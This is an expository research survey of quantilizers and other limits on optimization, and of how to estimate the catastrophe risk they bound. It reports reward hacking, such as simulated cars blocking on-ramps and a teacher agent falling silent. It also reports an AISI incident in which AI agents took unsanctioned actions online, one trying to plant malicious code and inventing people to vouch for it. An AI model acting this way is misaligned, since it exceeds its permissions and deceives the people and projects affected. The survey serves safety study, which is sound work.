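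This is reassuring about those two models, but they are small and old, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings. Kwa and colleagues consider it more likely that training would miss the catastrophic policies, since these are only one family among many that score well. They also note that a bounded reward removes the problem. But clipping the reward would create another problem for a stock-trading agent, because financial returns are heavy-tailed and the agent would have no extra incentive to avoid enormous losses.

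### Chi-squared penalties

The best limit depends on what the designer knows about the errors. If the designer knows only the average error under D, the most damage an adversary can do depends on the maximum ratio, and the quantilizer is the right choice. If the designer knows the average squared error, a few enormous errors are no longer possible, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the damage depends on the chi-squared divergence.

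Wu and colleagues derive a general formula for the best rule under a family of divergences, and the same reasoning applies to the chi-squared penalty. The resulting rule's probability ratio is zero up to some score and then rises linearly. Its shape lies between that of the quantilizer, whose ratio jumps from zero to 1/q and stays there, and that of the KL rule, whose ratio grows exponentially.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from another kind of knowledge, the correlation r between proxy and true reward over the situations and actions that a base policy produces. They define reward hacking as doing worse than the base policy on the true reward. Measuring both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy, they prove that

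true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared divergence)).

Suppose a 0.1-quantilizer makes a single decision. If the proxy scores are normally distributed, the top tenth averages 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, and the chi-squared divergence is 9. With r = 0.9, the theorem guarantees a true gain of about 0.5 standard deviations. With r = 0.8, the guarantee is slightly below zero, so even a fairly strong correlation does not rule out the quantilizer doing worse than D.

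Laidlaw and colleagues then trained policies in five environments. In a traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed and the true aim was short commutes. Without a penalty, the self-driving cars learned to block the highway's on-ramps, which kept the highway fast and left the cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely. The table gives the median true reward over five runs for two other environments, with the best penalty strength for each method. In the first, the policy doses insulin and the proxy favours low cost. In the second, the proxy is a small reward model and the true reward is a larger one.

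| Method | Insulin dosing (thousands) | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on each choice of action | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared penalty on each choice of action | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL penalty on all situations and actions reached | −48.9 | same as above |
| Chi-squared penalty on all situations and actions reached | −47.6 | same as above |

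Chi-squared does slightly better than KL in most of these comparisons, but the gap in RLHF (0.13) is smaller than the spread between the KL runs (0.27). For insulin dosing, what the penalty covers matters far more than which divergence it uses. A penalty on single choices fails under either divergence because slightly lower doses look harmless individually but add up to dangerous glucose levels.

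Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, turn this into a game like Taylor's. The policy maximizes its return under the worst true reward that has correlation r with the proxy. The solution again contains a chi-squared penalty, in a slightly different form. In five environments, their policies had better worst-case returns than those of Laidlaw and colleagues and competitive true rewards. The better worst-case returns are partly to be expected, since their method optimizes the worst case. They also found that the earlier policies sometimes reached situations the base policy never visits, where no guarantee holds. The network that estimates the probability ratio had too little training, and training it longer made such visits much rarer. The protection from limiting the ratio therefore depends on how accurately the designer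 can measure it.

For language models, the case for chi-squared is mainly theoretical. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) argues that KL penalties are too weak to stop a model from exploiting errors in its reward model, and adds a chi-squared penalty by changing one line of a common training method. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) applies the penalty when the model answers, by accepting or rejecting sampled answers. It also proves a limit on every such method. If the target is a better policy whose average probability ratio to the base model is C, where C is at least 16, then in some cases any such method falls short of the target by at least √C/4 times the reward model's root-mean-square error. For C = 100, the shortfall is at least 2.5 times the error.

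Recent work hasn't settled on one divergence. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) adds the KL and chi-squared penalties together. Wu and colleagues prove that their algorithm learns the true reward from human feedback at the same rate, up to a constant, for a class of divergences. But this result doesn't show which divergence limits the damage if the reward stays wrong.

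### Limits on capability, and errors in common actions

Another option is to limit the agent's capabilities. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, in its model, that a sufficiently capable agent maximizing a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true aim. It also proves that with suitably limited capabilities, some modest proxy lets the agent improve on the status quo. The designer would still have to find the right level of capability. A quantilizer can search as widely as its designer likes, because the bound restricts only the probability of each action.

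All the limits relative to D are weak against errors in common actions. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) illustrates this with five possible outputs, which the base distribution produces with probabilities of 50%, 30%, 16%, 3.5% and 0.5%, for an average true reward of 0.31. When the proxy overrates the two rarest outputs, gradually relaxing a KL-type penalty first raises the true reward to 0.67, then lowers it to 0.40. When the proxy instead overrates the most common output, the true reward falls from the start. A quantilizer would do no better here if the most common output ranks first. With q = 0.5, it would produce that output every time, even though this only doubles the output's probability.

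## Choosing the base distribution and estimating how often it leads to catastrophe

A quantilizer can multiply the risk of catastrophe under its base distribution D, so the designer needs a D with a small probability of catastrophe p, and evidence that p is small. MIRI warns that the method depends strongly on the choice of D.

Good actions also have to be common enough in D, because a quantilizer can raise their probability by a factor of at most 1/q, just as with catastrophes. A forum post, *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective*, gives the example of an AI system that can solve Sudoku puzzles, but not in the way a person does. If it learns D by imitating how people fill in the grid, its samples will usually fail. Suppose one sample in a million solves the puzzle. A 0.01-quantilizer then solves it at most one time in 10,000, and a designer who wants it to succeed half the time needs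 a q of two in a million. At that q, the p/q bound on the probability of catastrophe is low only if p is far smaller than two in a million. A useful D therefore makes good actions much more likely than catastrophic ones.

### Candidate distributions

The simplest D is a record of what people have done. A trading firm could score 100,000 past decisions and draw from the best of them. p should be small because people took these actions and the market survived. But conditions change, and an order that was harmless on a busy day may move the price on a quiet one. The quantilizer also can't find a plan that nobody at the firm has tried.

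An imitator, a model that predicts what the demonstrators would do in the present situation, can propose new actions that fit new circumstances. Arguing that p is small then requires evidence that people in this job rarely cause a catastrophe, and separate evidence that the model behaves as they do.

D could also give every program of a certain length the same probability. The designer then doesn't have to trust any person or model, and p is tiny because almost all random programs do nothing of interest. But useful programs are rare too. If a useful program needs u particular bits to be right, a random program has them with probability 2^−u, so q must be about that small. If the easiest catastrophic program needs v particular bits, p is about 2^−v, and p/q is about 2^(u−v). To get this below 1%, the catastrophic program must need at least seven more bits than the useful one. There is no general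 reason to expect that, and a program that seizes resources may well be simpler than one that does a delicate job. Choosing uniformly over plans or motor commands has the same problem. Human behaviour makes a better D because people avoid catastrophic plans for reasons unrelated to how complicated those plans are.

### A language model as the base distribution

A pretrained language model imitates the people who wrote its training text. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn proposes prompting such a model with the statement that a good person wants to accomplish a task and will now describe how. D is then the distribution of the model's continuations. Human writing covers far more tasks than the records of any one profession, but not everyone who wrote it meant well. Jermyn points out that the model might continue in the voice of someone who only thinks they are good.

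Jermyn concludes that quantilizing adds little to such a model. A single draw is about as safe and as limited as a random good person, so it is very unlikely either to take over the world or to solve problems in quantum chemistry. Taking the best of many draws gives more capable plans because it reaches plans that are less likely under D, but it can also select a text in which a deceptive AI poses as a brilliant and well-meaning biologist. Selection also takes a lot of computing power, since finding a plan in the best hundredth requires about 100 samples and yields log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits of selection. Jermyn suspects that a larger model would be a better use of that computing power.

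One reply objects that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that don't start from a generative model, in cases where the training distribution is safe and light filtering is enough. They were never meant to make generative models safer. According to the reply, a training distribution that was unsafe from the start is a greater concern than the trade-off between filtering and safety. This seems right, since the designer chooses the factor 1/q but has no comparable control over p for text from the internet. The reply also suggests training a second model on the filtered outputs to save computing power.

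Another commenter proposes feeding a model's outputs back into its training data, so that the standard of research it imitates rises over time. Jermyn finds this only mildly reassuring, because a continuous path may lead from the median human to a very dangerous model. A simple calculation supports this doubt. If each round replaced D with the top 5% of the previous D, three rounds could make an action 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 times as likely as at the start, so a p measured at the start would be little guide to the result.

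*RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021) describes a prompted language model as a quantilizer whose q equals the probability that a human would write that prompt. If a fraction r of human texts begins with the prompt, a harmful continuation can be up to 1/r times as common after it as in human text overall. For a paragraph-long prompt, r may be less than one in a trillion. The fact that most human writing is harmless is therefore almost no evidence about what follows a particular prompt, so the designer has to estimate p for the prompted model directly.

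### Predictions that leave nothing to select from

A model that imitates one person can be so accurate that it leaves a quantilizer little choice. Suppose a model of a trader gives 99.9% probability to the order she is about to place and 0.1% to everything else. A 0.01-quantilizer will then place that order at least 90% of the time. Otherwise it will choose from the remaining 0.1%, which may reflect the model's mistakes more than anything she would do. A better model shrinks that 0.1% further, until the quantilizer simply copies her.

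The trader could randomize on purpose, but it is unclear how she would do that with complicated plans. The designer could instead get variation by pooling many different traders, but p would then be an average over all of them, including the most reckless.

A third remedy is to vary circumstances that shouldn't matter, such as the order in which the options appear on her screen or the last news story she read. The argument is that she passes over most plans because they didn't occur to her, not because she rejected them, so changing what comes to mind should produce plans she would have been content with. But it is hard to tell which circumstances don't matter. If the designer varies the reported state of the market, then during a panic the model will propose orders that suit a calm day. Any estimate of p has to come from D after such changes.

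### Estimating p by counting

Suppose n independent draws from D produce no catastrophe. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

Suppose a designer draws n independent actions from the base distribution and none causes a catastrophe. The probability p that a single action is catastrophic is then probably below 3/n, since with any larger p, at least one catastrophe would have occurred with a probability of more than 95%. A quantilizer that samples from the top fraction q of the base distribution has a risk of at most p/q. To guarantee that this risk stays below some target, p must be at most the target times q, so the designer needs about 3/(target × q) trials without a catastrophe.

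| Target for the quantilizer's risk | q | Largest acceptable p | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.001 | 3,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 30,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 300,000 |
| One in a million | 0.01 | 0.00000001 | 300 million |

A single catastrophe among the trials raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

These numbers are valid only if the trials are independent, and independent trials are hard to collect. A firm with 200 traders and 250 trading days a year collects 300,000 trader-days in six years. But all 200 work in the same market, and a bank failure can make ordinary trades dangerous for all of them on the same day. If traders tend to go wrong on the same days, the data are equivalent to closer to 1,500 independent trials, one for each day. The upper limit on p is then 0.2%, and the bound at q = 0.01 is 20% instead of 0.1%.

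Tests of present AI agents are usually much smaller. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations on the internet in 10 of those runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to vouch for it. As an illustration only, 10 out of 122 is 8.2%, so a quantilizer with these agents' behavior as its base distribution D and q = 0.1 would have an upper bound of 82% on the probability of such events.

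The 8.2% pools runs from seven models, so it doesn't describe any one of them. Nine of the ten events occurred in the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other occurred in the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate for Mythos 5 alone is 21%, which puts p/q above 1 at q = 0.1. The other five models had no such events in 44 runs, which still leaves an upper limit of about 7% on their rate as a group.

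AISI had also switched off the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse and deliberately allowed internet access, and in some runs a faulty prompt implied that no permitted solution existed. The runs were not independent either, because some agents found and reused accounts that another agent had left behind. Most importantly, AISI counted unsanctioned actions rather than catastrophes, and it found no resulting harm in the real world.

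### Why nobody can count catastrophes this way

If p is 0.00001, the limit for a target of 0.1% at q = 0.01, then 300,000 trials cause three catastrophes on average. Even if p is ten times smaller, the test has a 26% chance of causing at least one. It would be absurd to run such a test when the catastrophe is a real market crash. Nobody would survive the worst catastrophes to record them, so a clean record is weaker evidence that they are rare than the formula suggests.

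One substitute is to draw actions from D without carrying them out, and have experts or a simulation judge each one. If the reviewers miss a fifth of the dangerous proposals at random, the designer can correct for this by raising the estimate by a quarter. But if they always miss one kind of danger, the estimate will leave it out no matter how many actions they review.

It also helps to split the event into stages. A firm might find that one trading day in 1,000 has a serious disruption and judge that one disruption in 100 would grow into a crash, which gives a p of 0.00001. The firm can get the first figure by counting past disruptions, but the second has to come from a model of the market or from expert judgement, and any error in it changes p by the same factor.

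### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

When D is a trained model, the designer can also use the model's own probabilities and internal workings. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this on three small language models with one, two and four layers. They fed the models random inputs from eight simple distributions and asked how often a given token (a word or part of one) would be the model's top choice. They picked tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which they had measured with about four billion samples. They then limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs of the model. Plain counting nearly always gives zero with so few runs, and you can't tell from a zero whether the probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

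The more successful methods used *importance sampling*, which draws from a second distribution that makes the rare event common and then corrects for the change. Suppose dangerous actions have a total probability of one in a million under D, and the second distribution makes each of them 100,000 times as likely. They then appear in about one in ten draws, and dividing that frequency by 100,000 gives an estimate of the original probability.

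The weak point is the choice of the second distribution. If it almost never produces half of the dangerous actions, the estimate will usually be half the true p. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage and warns that the estimate can collapse even when the sampler produces many rare events. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) gets its second distribution by altering the model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more readily.

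Wu and Hilton also tried *activation extrapolation*, which fits a distribution to the model's internal activations and calculates how much of its tail would trigger the event. This was less accurate than importance sampling but better than counting, and it doesn't require finding an example of the event. They give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen hash is infeasible, but one can calculate the probability of that hash by treating the output as random. Their experiments covered only single tokens, and they acknowledge that the main concern is long outputs, such as plans that an agent forms and carries out.

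Another approach multiplies the probabilities of a series of steps towards the event, so that five steps, each with a probability of one in ten, give one in 100,000. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) does this with score levels that adapt to the model. It also argues that a measure of accuracy should be able to penalize underestimates and overestimates differently. This matters for a quantilizer because an overestimate of p makes the designer more cautious than necessary, while an underestimate gives a false bound.

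Jones, Tong and colleagues instead extrapolate from the worst cases in a small test in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). For each query, they estimate the probability that the model gives a harmful answer, which may be above zero even if the model nearly always refuses. They then take the ten highest probabilities, transform them so that the tail of the distribution should follow a straight line, and extend the line to a larger number of queries.

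They tried this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude models from 2024. From 900 queries, they forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. They were less accurate at forecasting the chance that at least one answer in a whole deployment would be harmful, which is closer to what p measures. Those forecasts, made from 1,000 queries, were off by a factor of about 20 on average (on a logarithmic scale). If p were 20 times higher than a forecast of 0.00001, the quantilizer's bound at q = 0.01 would be 2% instead of 0.1%.

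Jones and colleagues extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude and assumed that later queries come from the same distribution as the test. A new kind of task breaks this assumption, but the quantilizer's own selection doesn't, because the factor 1/q already accounts for it. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often ordinary prompts cause twelve models to consume extreme amounts of computing resources. The estimates varied substantially between models and between prompt distributions, so a designer who changes either has to estimate p again.

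Most of these methods require a test that recognizes the bad output, which the proof of the p/q bound does not need. Importance sampling also requires some idea of where bad outputs are likely to be found. These methods can give a far smaller upper limit on p than counting can, but only for catastrophes that somebody has thought to describe.

### The cost of an imperfect imitator

An imitator's distribution, D′, is never exactly D. Let ε be the *total variation distance* between them, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that D and D′ give to any event. A catastrophe is an event, so its probability under D′ is at most p + ε. (This also holds for actions that only sometimes lead to catastrophe, because c(a) lies between 0 and 1.) Quantilizing D′ therefore gives

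P(catastrophe) ≤ (p + ε)/q.

With ε = 0.001 and q = 0.01, the imitator's error adds 10 percentage points to the bound. If p is 0.00001, the bound rises from 0.1% to 10.1%.

The worst case is that the imitator gives probability 0.001 to a plan that has probability zero under D, such as breaking into the exchange's computers. That plan has by far the highest score, so a 0.01-quantilizer built on the imitator chooses it one day in ten.

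An ε of this size is hard to detect. If a judge sees one action, equally likely to come from a trader or from the imitator, even the best possible judge can identify the source only 50% + ε/2 of the time, or 50.05%. In a test with 10,000 guesses, chance alone moves the result by about half a percentage point, ten times the judge's advantage over random guessing. Reviewers who look for plainly inhuman actions can do better. If they find none in 3,000 draws, they can put an upper limit of 0.001 on the probability of such actions. To bring the added risk down to 0.1 percentage points, they would again need 300,000 draws without one.

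Ordinary training barely penalizes an imitator for giving a small probability to actions no human would take. It rewards the imitator for assigning high probability to what the demonstrators did, which amounts to minimizing KL(D, D′). Moving 0.1% of the imitator's probability from human actions to actions no human would take increases that divergence by only −ln(0.999), or about 0.001.

A limit on the ratio of D′ to D would be much more useful than a limit on ε. If D′ gives no action more than twice the probability that D gives it, the bound only doubles, to 2p/q, and any action with zero probability under D also has zero probability under D′.

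### Imitators in unfamiliar situations

An imitator may match people closely in tests and still fail in new situations. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that even an ideal imitator has this problem. Their ideal imitator considers every computable hypothesis about the demonstrators and weights each one by its simplicity and its fit to the data.

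1. Take any hypothesis that predicts the demonstrators well.
2. Alter it so that it makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened yet, and afterwards predicts whatever actions maximize U.
3. Both versions fit the past equally well, so no amount of past data favours the original.
4. The altered version is longer by Δ bits, enough to describe the event, U and a search for the best actions. Its weight is therefore at least 2^−Δ times that of the original.

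Once the event happens, the imitator gives the maximizing behaviour a probability of at least about 2^−Δ, even if the demonstrators would never act that way. More data helps only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. They compare it to self-driving car developers still encountering new road conditions despite having enormous datasets.

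Their theorem concerns agents with a limit on KL divergence, which can switch completely to maximizing if the limit is about Δ bits. A quantilizer is more restricted, because it can raise the probability of that behaviour by at most a factor of 1/q. With q = 0.01, the probability could reach 10% if Δ is 10 bits, but only about one in ten million if Δ is 30. Nobody knows how to measure Δ for a real imitator, so this doesn't settle how safe a quantilizer would be. But the factor of 1/q does mean that the danger from unfamiliar situations grows quickly as q shrinks.

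Cohen and colleagues also trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, using Mixtral, an open language model, as both the base policy and the student. The reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies, with empty replies counted as neutral. With a KL limit of 20 nats (units of the natural logarithm) for the whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing, so the student stayed silent too. With a limit of 10 nats, it moved partway towards this behaviour. GPT-3.5 compared the transcripts and rated the untrained base model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's in 89% of cases.

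If an agent can adopt a behaviour with certainty at a KL divergence of 10 nats from the base model, the base model gives that behaviour a probability of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so they conclude that the base model assigns too much probability to simple behaviour of this kind. They didn't test a quantilizer, and the silent teacher was unhelpful rather than catastrophic. But the result is evidence that a real imitator's errors may be concentrated on simple, inhuman behaviour that an optimizer can find.

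Their remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis assigns to it. Where the hypotheses disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a human for help. If the true description of the demonstrators is among the plausible hypotheses, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than D does.

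A quantilizer could use the same imitator. It would go down the ranking, adding up the pessimistic probabilities until they reached q, then divide each by q and draw an action. If the total never reached q, it would use the leftover probability for asking for help. No action's probability could exceed D(a)/q, so the original p/q bound would hold without ε. The designer would only have to add the small chance that the true description has dropped out of the plausible set, which the imitator's settings can make as low as desired.

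Cohen and colleagues prove that this imitator's requests for help become rare in the long run, but nobody has found a practical way to compute the imitator. Comparing several separately trained models might approximate it. Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover every relevant hypothesis about what the demonstrators would do.

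## Choosing q: what better performance costs in risk

Once a designer has an upper limit on p, the choice of q depends on how much risk is acceptable. Let δ be the highest probability of catastrophe that the designer will tolerate in one draw. The bound p/q stays within δ as long as

q ≥ p/δ.

Suppose a trading firm puts p at one in 100,000 and accepts a one in 5,000 chance of causing a market crash. Then q must be at least 0.00001/0.0002 = 0.05, so the program may sample from the top 5% of plans but from no smaller fraction. The minimum q is proportional to p, so if p is really three times as high, the firm needs q = 0.15. If an imitator replaces the traders and its total variation distance from them could be 0.0001, then p + ε replaces p, and the minimum q rises to 0.55.

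If p is greater than δ, the formula requires a q above 1, but q can't exceed 1. The firm then can't show that even copying its own traders is safe enough, so it needs a safer D or a different task.

### What a smaller q buys

The rule gives the smallest q with acceptable risk, but a designer may have good reason to choose a larger one. Suppose the scores of plans under D follow a normal distribution. Plans in the top fraction q then score, on average, h/q standard deviations above D's mean, where h is the height of the standard normal curve at the cutoff for that fraction.

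| q | Average score above D's average (standard deviations) | Bound on the probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | p |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 2p |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 10p |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 100p |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1,000p |
| 0.000001 | 4.95 | 1,000,000p |

If the firm's plans earn 30 on average with a standard deviation of 20, the top tenth averages 65, the top hundredth 83 and the top thousandth 97. Setting q = 0.1 therefore gives more than half of the improvement available at q = 0.001, with a hundredth of the risk. The firm with the doubtful imitator loses much of the possible improvement because of its doubt, since the top 55% averages only 0.72 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.06 for the top 5%.

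These are gains in U, and the gain in true value may be smaller. If U is the sum of the true value and an independent error, both normal with the same spread, the expected gain in true value is half the gain in U. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) notes that if the errors have a heavy enough tail, the average true value of everything above a cutoff in the proxy (here U) can fall as the cutoff rises. A quantilizer obtains exactly this average. When it falls, a smaller q gives worse performance and a higher bound on risk.

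The trade-off is quite different for a task at which D almost always fails, such as the Sudoku puzzle that one sample in a million solves. Let s be the probability that a draw from D succeeds, and let U be 1 for success and 0 for failure. If q is at least s, the quantilizer succeeds with probability s/q, so solving the puzzle regularly requires a q near one in a million.

The probability of success and the bound on the probability of catastrophe both grow in proportion to 1/q, so the quantilizer causes at most p/s catastrophes per success, whichever q the designer picks. If D succeeds once in a million draws and causes a catastrophe once in 100 million, the quantilizer causes at most one catastrophe per 100 successes.

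### q as a number of bits

*Quantilizer ≡ Optimizer with a Bounded Amount of Output*, a 2021 LessWrong post by itaibn0, argues that a quantilizer is nothing new and performs about as well as a perfect optimizer that can output only log₂(1/q) bits. For a q of one in a million, the limit is about 20 bits. The argument ignores a constant number of extra bits.

- The quantilizer does at least as well as the optimizer. Suppose D draws strategies at random, so that a strategy with an n-bit description turns up about once in 2ⁿ draws. The best n-bit strategy then fills a fraction 2⁻ⁿ of D by itself. With q = 2⁻ⁿ, everything the quantilizer keeps must score at least as high.
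- The optimizer does at least as well as the quantilizer. A short program can generate a long pseudorandom list of strategies from D. About one in 2ⁿ of them belongs to the top 2⁻ⁿ, so the first of these almost certainly appears within a few times 2ⁿ entries. The optimizer can name its position on the list in about n bits.

MIRI researchers had already considered controlling an AI system by restricting its inputs and outputs, and found this unsatisfactory. The post therefore calls quantilizers a failure.

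One reply is that a quantilizer is safe or capable only relative to its base distribution. Almost all random motor commands leave a coffee-making robot twitching on the floor, so a quantilizer over random commands needs an extremely small q. But suppose people steer the robot with a joystick and make coffee half the time. A 0.25-quantilizer over a model of those people will do better than they do, with only two bits of selection. This is still technically the same as a human imitator whose random seed a superintelligent system controls through two bits.

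The equivalence holds, but it doesn't make quantilizers a failure, because the number of bits limits how hard the agent selects, while the base distribution D determines what it selects from. An optimizer that can send any 20 bits might send a short, dangerous program, whereas one that uses 20 bits to pick one of a million human plans can only produce a human plan.

Gillen (2023), in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, treats −log q as the agent's optimization power. This matches Vanessa Kosoy's measure of intelligence, which depends on how rarely a random policy does as well as the agent. If the random policies come from a broader distribution than D, the two measures differ by a fixed constant. For a model of human behaviour, this constant reflects everything people already do better than chance. Gillen suggests thinking of a 0.001-quantilizer over human actions as roughly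 as intelligent as a one-in-1,000 human, but warns against trusting this intuition too much.

A railway example shows how much depends on D. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) describe a junction where two switches can each send a train straight on or make it turn. Humans value the four settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for the one that causes a crash, 0. The agent's values are the same, except that it values the crash at 1. Cross and colleagues prove that in any finite world where people consider no state perfect and don't value all states equally, a proxy that is wrong about a single state can drive the true value to its minimum in the limit of optimization. They say that their results motivate designs that limit optimization, such as quantilizers.

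But if D picks among the four settings uniformly, quantilizing hardly helps. The average true value is 0.5 under D, 0.45 for q = 0.5 and 0 for q = 0.25. If D instead imitates signallers who choose the crash once in 10,000 times and the best setting nine times in ten, a 0.1-quantilizer crashes the trains once in 1,000 times and otherwise picks the best setting.

### Setting q too high or too low

Apart from the risk limit, a designer can lose value by setting q too high or too low. Suppose 90% of plans under D are ordinary, with a score and a true value of 10. Another 9.5% are skilled, with a score and a true value of 60. The remaining 0.5% exploit an error in U and score 900, but their true value is −500.

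| q | Share of exploits | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 19.2 | 12.2 |
| 0.5 | 1% | 28.4 | 14.4 |
| 0.1 | 5% | 102 | 32 |
| 0.02 | 25% | 270 | −80 |
| 0.005 | 100% | 900 | −500 |

At q = 0.5, the quantilizer keeps so many ordinary plans that it barely improves on D. At q = 0.005, it keeps only exploits. The best choice is q = 0.1, where the top fraction holds all the skilled plans and no ordinary ones. The average score rises all the way down the table, so it does not indicate which q is best.

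If there were no skilled plans and every high score came from an exploit, no q below 1 would improve on D, and the designer would need a better U.

One alternative is to sample from all plans whose score is within some percentage of the highest. This keeps out mediocre plans but is more likely to keep only harmful ones. In the example, a margin of 10% leaves only the exploits. Capping the score works better. If no plan can score more than 60, exploits tie with skilled plans, and the quantilizer picks an exploit 5% of the time for every q of 0.1 or less. The designer needs to know that a safe plan can reach the cap. This is plausible for a robot that must make one paperclip, has wire and tools within reach, and gets no credit for a second paperclip.

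The best q also varies between tasks. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues tested agents on a grid with one, two or four good tiles, each worth 0.9, and one corrupt tile that showed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing. The degree of quantilizing that earned the most true reward changed with the number of good tiles. An agent that picks at random among the tiles that look good would land on the corrupt one half the time if there is one good tile, but a fifth of the time if there are four.

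*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* contains a formal parallel in its result on limited capabilities. At the lowest capability in its model, a policy chosen without any information about the world is useless but harmless, like a humanoid robot that falls over and lies there.

### When quantilizing gives the best guarantee

Even the best q may give a worse guarantee than plain imitation or plain optimization, depending on what U leaves out. Carey studies this with the *robust reward problem*. An action's true performance is U(a) + I(a), where I is an unknown *implicit reward* that contains everything missing from U. The designer knows only that I averages at least −k under D. The aim is to find the rule with the highest guaranteed performance, which is its expected performance under the worst I that satisfies this bound.

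The answer depends on whether the implicit reward has limits.

| Implicit reward of an action | Rule with the best guarantee | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|
| Never above c | Quantilizer | Its expected U − k/q − c(1 − q)/q |
| Never below −c | Maximizer or imitator, whichever guarantees more | Highest U − c, or average U under D − k |
| No limit either way | Imitator | Average U under D − k |

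Taylor's optimality theorem applies when the implicit reward has an upper limit, but the best q may still be 1, which means imitating D. For example, if U gives all actions nearly the same score, departing from D adds risk with almost no benefit.

When the implicit reward has a lower limit but no upper limit, no action can do more than c of hidden harm, but some may bring huge hidden benefits. Carey shows that quantilizing is never the best choice in this case.

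1. Let λ be the smallest ratio of an action's probability under the rule to its probability under D. The rule then amounts to copying D with probability λ and doing something else the rest of the time.
2. An adversary can attach the full harm c to everything in the "something else" part, and a large hidden benefit to the action that the rule neglects most. The benefit keeps the average under D at −k.
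3. The rule's performance is then at most a weighted average of the imitator's guarantee and the maximizer's, so it can't exceed the larger of the two.

Carey's proof ends with the claim that this average can't exceed either guarantee. That claim is too strong, but the conclusion follows as long as the average can't exceed the larger guarantee.

In the trader example with k = 10, the imitator guarantees 22.4. If no hidden harm exceeds 50, a maximizer choosing among the six plans guarantees 900 − 50 = 850, while a 0.2-quantilizer guarantees 92 − 50 = 42. If hidden harms can reach 2,000, the maximizer guarantees −1,100 and the quantilizer −1,908, so imitation is best.

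If hidden harms and hidden benefits can both be arbitrarily large, every rule except imitating D can do arbitrarily badly, because it takes some action more often than D does and another less often. The 0.2-quantilizer takes plan 2 five times as often as the traders and never holds the index fund. If plan 2 does enormous hidden harm, and the index fund brings enough hidden benefit to offset it under D, the quantilizer multiplies the expected harm by five and loses the benefit.

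Taylor raised the possibility that most ordinary human actions have very good or very bad distant consequences through butterfly effects, and that a superintelligent system could predict which actions will turn out well and which badly. The case without an upper limit may be the realistic one for an agent with wide freedom to act in the world. An upper limit is easier to defend for narrow tasks, where the main worry is that U omits some harm.

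These results concern expected performance. The bound on the probability of catastrophe still holds in all three cases, because the inequality Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q doesn't depend on the implicit reward. But the bound doesn't protect against losing a rare benefit. A designer could define the absence of that benefit as the catastrophe, but p would then be close to 1 and the bound would be uninformative.

### Deriving q from the error of the proxy

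To use the rule q ≥ p/δ, a designer must choose a tolerated risk δ, and may have no principled way to do so. Gillen objects to setting q from a tolerated cost because we don't know the cost function or how much cost is too much, and proposes deriving q from the proxy's accuracy instead.

Gillen's proxy is a probability distribution over possible utility functions, learned for example from people's ratings of completed tasks. By testing the proxy on data kept out of its training, a designer can get a *generalization bound*, an upper limit B on its average error on new cases from the same distribution, D. By Taylor's theorem on quantilizers, the average error under the agent's rule is then at most B/q (after a shift that makes all errors non-negative). The agent chooses the rule with the best worst case across all utility functions that fit this limit. A more accurate proxy allows a smaller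 q, and an agent in unfamiliar situations optimizes less.

If B limits the average distance between the proxy and the true utility, the best rule is always a quantilizer. Gillen mainly uses a different measure of error, based on how much probability the proxy gave to the true value. Under that measure, the best rule sometimes isn't a quantilizer, because it also drops the highest-scoring actions if their estimates are too noisy.

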